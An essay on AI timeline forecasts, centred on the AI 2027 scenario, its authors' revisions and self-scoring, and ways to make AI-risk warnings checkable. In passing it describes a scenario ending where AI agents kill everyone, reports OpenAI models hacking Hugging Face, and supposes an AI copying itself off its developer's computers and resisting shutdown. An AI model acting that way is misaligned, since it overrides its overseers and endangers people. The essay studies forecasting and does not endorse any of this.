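The date in the most famous dated scenario has not yet passed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, people slow the race down. In the other, as summarised in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI agents kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

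The title of *AI 2027* reads like a prediction for that year, but 2027 was only the single year its authors thought most likely. They thought a later date more likely than not. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) shows how both can be true, using a later forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would arrive by then. He gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, his median, and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after 2050.

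AI 2027's authors had stated their later medians before progress looked slow, so they did not invent them afterwards, as a sceptic might suspect. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2025, two months before publication, that his median had moved to 2028. The subtitle of the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". However, the authors waited until November 2025 to add a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year. In a discussion under Ord's essay, one of them said that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing and that changing a near-final draft would have been a lot of work.

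Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the history of their estimates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AI will reach the level of top experts. The April 2026 figures are calculated from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The earliest estimates used slightly different definitions.

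| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers covered the revisions badly. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that the authors now expected AI to write code by itself in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". As Lifland and colleagues point out, several articles compared the year previously given as most likely with a new median, which made the change look much bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years. But the authors concede that they had not made the old medians easy to find.

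In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored their own predictions and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They had expected AI to score 85 per cent on a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best system scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average pace of 75 per cent, but they chose a less flattering method that gave less weight to their many predictions about computing power.

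Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the pace had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent by August 2026. They also listed their failures. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and their biggest error was on public attention to AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen. But the new score left out some of the older predictions, including those about test results in mid-2025. AI had fallen well short on the programming test, so leaving out that result probably made the new score look better.

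Scores like these also depend on the scorer's estimate of AI's starting level. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scorers explained that the mark for how much AI was speeding up software research was especially low, at 17 per cent, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025. An outsider who kept the original estimate would have given a different mark for the same year.

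In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their views in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

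The authors now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company that had one would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

### The dispute over short timelines

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about forecasts that human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is only a few years away. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that exaggerated claims about AGI gave AI companies free publicity and made governments want their products. He fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives. He still wants far more work on safety, because even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare.

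OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, then declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and that his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Neither could have known that yet, since the most prominent forecasts gave dates of 2027 or later.

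The same article, excerpted from a December 2025 piece in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety and governance. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that AGI would deserve urgent work even if it were 30 years away.

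Russell is right that a danger can be serious without being near. But many people heard about AI risk through claims that it was near, and they may not distinguish the two claims. In 2023 some people in AI safety already feared that the public would look back on that year's warnings in 2028 and laugh, just as the real danger was growing. Others replied that impressive advances in AI would continue, so the warnings would look reasonable. A third group thought that useful and apparently harmless systems would make the warnings look silly. The disagreement matters because a missed date damages a warner's credibility less if the audience can see that the underlying trend has continued.

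Some campaigners reject cautious wording. They argue that politicians don't act urgently on a warning full of qualifications, and that people who hear "10 per cent" often decide to take the chance. One campaigner, who puts the chance of disaster at about 90 per cent, is willing to look foolish if humanity survives. The laboratory finding that people relaxed when they saw a low probability partly supports this argument, but it doesn't justify claiming more certainty than one has. Someone who believes the chance is 10 per cent but says disaster "will" happen is misleading the audience, and will probably be wrong in public.

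### What happened in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, it was clear that the critics had dismissed the forecasts of AI abilities too early. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect what those leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

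The largest surprise was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's computer-checked solution came in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

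Todd was wrong too. He gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, and forecast that it would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI passed that score a year early and reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

Whether forecasters seem to have overestimated or underestimated AI progress depends on when someone checks their predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters had, overall, slightly overestimated AI's performance on that year's tests. Todd, looking back from October 2026, found that most had underestimated it. A critic who judged the forecasters at the end of 2025 would have had that year's evidence but missed the larger underestimate.

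These results support the people who said AI would soon be very capable, but they do not show that it will escape control or kill anyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus tells viewers of Coxon's television interview not to worry about extinction by 2030. He could be right about that even though he misjudged progress in mathematics.

The 2025 revisions also did not end the influence of the people who made them. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the website of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. One hearing can't measure public trust, but politicians were evidently still listening to him.

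### Rewriting "AI will escape control by 2027"

A warning that AI will escape human control by 2027 is almost impossible to judge right or wrong. "By 2027" could mean before that year starts or before it ends, and "escape human control" could mean many things. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a campaigner who had given this warning could claim to have been right, and a critic could reply that the company soon had its models back under control.

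A better version begins with an event that outsiders could confirm, such as an AI system copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control and running there for 30 days while people try to shut it down. The campaigner then adds that the forecast applies only if no law or treaty has stopped companies from training more capable models. If one has, the forecast counts as neither a success nor a failure.

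Next, the campaigner gives a probability for each year. The figures here are invented.

| When the escape first happens | Forecast at the start of 2027 | Forecast after a safe 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | – |
| 2028 | 10% | 11% |
| 2029 | 8% | 9% |
| 2030 | 7% | 8% |
| After 2030, or never | 65% | 72% |

The campaigner can calculate the right-hand column without forming a new opinion. Once 2027 has passed safely, the remaining probabilities, which add up to 90 per cent, must add up to 100 per cent, so the campaigner divides each by 0.9. The chance of an escape by the end of 2030 falls from 35 to 28 per cent, although the figure for 2028 rises slightly. If the campaigner instead moved every forecast one year later, and gave a 35 per cent chance of an escape by the end of 2031, they would be ignoring the evidence from 2027.

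One safe year is weak evidence, so the campaigner also needs to name signs that would change the forecast far more. Suppose the sign is a report from independent testers, by the end of 2027, that a leading model can copy itself and resist shutdown in a realistic test. The campaigner thinks such a report is 80 per cent likely if an escape is coming by 2030 and 30 per cent likely if it isn't. If the report appears, Bayes' rule raises the forecast of an escape by 2030 from 28 per cent to about 51. If testers look properly and don't find these abilities, the forecast falls to about 10 per cent.

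Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 2027 passes without an AI escaping, someone who said AI "will" escape scores 1, the worst possible score. The campaigner who gave 10 per cent scores 0.01, and a sceptic who gave 1 per cent scores 0.0001. The sceptic did better, but the difference is too small to justify changing sides.

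Their scores on the sign differ much more clearly. The campaigner's figures imply a 44 per cent chance of an alarming report in a year without an escape. Suppose the sceptic gives it 10 per cent. If the report appears, the campaigner scores 0.31 and the sceptic 0.81. If it doesn't, the campaigner scores 0.19 and the sceptic 0.01. Twenty questions like this, on different abilities, would show a good deal about which of them understands the technology, even without a disaster.

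### Which practices work

Ord argues for giving ranges instead of single dates. His own estimate for AI that transforms the world has a median of 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks academics hear a named year as a median, while most people hear it as the point when they can start complaining that the prediction failed. He expects such complaints in 2027, because so many people heard of the 2027 scenario as a sharp prediction.

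A range of 97 years is honest but almost impossible to refute, and of little help to a listener. One reader told Ord that friends found even "between 2030 and 2040" hopelessly vague. A range is more useful when divided into periods that matter to the audience. Ord does this with Kokotajlo's forecast, which gave a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next and 13 per cent during the one after. A politician can plan with those figures, and anyone can score the first of them in January 2029.

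The range also has to appear where people will see it. *AI 2027* had caveats in its text, but its title named a single year. The November 2026 update has the same fault. Its text gives conditions and probabilities, but its heading includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which critics will quote if progress slows.

A related problem is that vivid detail makes a forecast less likely to be right, a trade-off Lifland describes in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If a story has eight independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely, the whole story has only a 43 per cent chance of coming true (0.9⁸). Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more believable. The detail did give Lifland and Kokotajlo something to score, which a vaguer forecast would not have done.

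A warning tied to an ability rather than a date still holds if progress is slow. A researcher might say, for example, that a model will need much stronger safeguards once it can do most of the work of designing its successor. Such a warning works only if the ability itself creates the danger. The proposed threshold of 10²³ calculations soon applied to harmless systems because it measured how much computing went into a model, not what the model could do.

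Someone who warns of disaster without giving a date may also be avoiding any test of the warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when disaster will come. He may honestly not know, but this means nobody can check his judgement against a predicted date.

Small forecasts with near dates are a partial remedy. Rode tells climate scientists that people who want the public to believe their big predictions must first show they can make little ones. The AI field has begun to do this. In 2021 Kokotajlo described what he expected of AI up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten credits him with getting nearly all of it right. Some dates were off. He expected AI to master the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. His record is a good reason to take his views on AI's abilities seriously, but, as the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament suggested, it is much weaker evidence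 about whether AI will kill people.

An outsider can also make a forecast checkable. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt counts this forecast as failed if AI clearly can't automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by the start of July 2027.

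Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. He sketched milestones along the way, such as AI succeeding by March 2026 at most engineering tasks that take a person a day. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50 per cent, so one failure would not prove its leaders incompetent. But he asked them to say so if the prediction failed, and to change their views in response.

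He has since applied this standard to himself. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he admits that he had expected AI to manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy to check, and that the true figure seems to be about 20 times. Readers can see from this which part of his reasoning failed and how far to adjust his other estimates.

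Nobody has measured whether such admissions win public trust. The snow-forecast experiments suggest that revising an estimate usually damages trust less than being wrong, but the students in them saw both forecasts in full. A newspaper reader may see only a headline saying that an expert has pushed back the predicted date of human extinction. The case for publishing revisions is strongest for people who will read them, such as officials, journalists and other researchers.

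### When a revision moves the goalposts

In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) accuses him of quietly pushing the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction, and Musk did not respond. The accusation is fair because Musk made a new forecast without accounting for the old one. He also changed the claim, from AI smarter than any one person to AI that is superhuman at all digital work.

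A forecaster can honestly change a predicted date, and one who never changed an estimate would be ignoring evidence. An honest forecaster leaves the failed forecast on the record, counts it as a failure, gives the new evidence and keeps the same definition of the event. The direction of the changes also matters, because if everyone can predict that a forecaster will add another year next year, the current estimate should already include it.

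*AI 2027* does well by most of these standards. Kokotajlo and colleagues kept their old estimates public and gave reasons for most of the changes. Their dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so they were not just postponing a disaster that failed to arrive. In April 2026 they explained that AI had improved at programming faster than they had expected, and in November they tried to work out why their model had been too slow.

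They do less well on definitions. Their main milestone was a "superhuman coder" in 2025, then a slightly less demanding "automated coder", and by November 2026 a "superhuman AI researcher". They had technical reasons for these changes, but readers can't compare dates for different milestones. Their series of forecasts for AI at the level of top experts is a fairer guide to how far their views have moved.

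The field as a whole does not fit the pattern Rode and Fischbeck found, in which the predicted catastrophe stayed about 20 years away for half a century. Toner observes that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away, while their opponents saw no sign of it arriving within 30. According to Ord, many of those with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. The predicted date has therefore moved earlier. Shared enthusiasm could explain this shift, but people who keep postponing a failed prediction move the date later.

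Sceptics can move goalposts too, for instance by calling a task impossible for AI and then, once AI has done it, unimportant. *My AI Predictions for 2027* shows how to avoid this. Its author thinks the scenario is far too fast, but realised that being proved right wouldn't count without a public forecast, and so predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. If METR's estimate is right, AI was already speeding up its own development in late 2026, and this prediction looks doubtful.

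The most likely loophole for *AI 2027* is a condition that Lifland and colleagues added in August 2026, when they said their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That makes sense for a warning, because people might act on it and slow AI down. But companies never move as fast as they could, so almost any delay could seem to excuse a missed date. The November version, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, is better, though Lifland and colleagues should say before the end of 2027 what would count as substantial. An international halt to training would be a good reason to set the forecast aside, but a new law requiring more paperwork from companies would not be.
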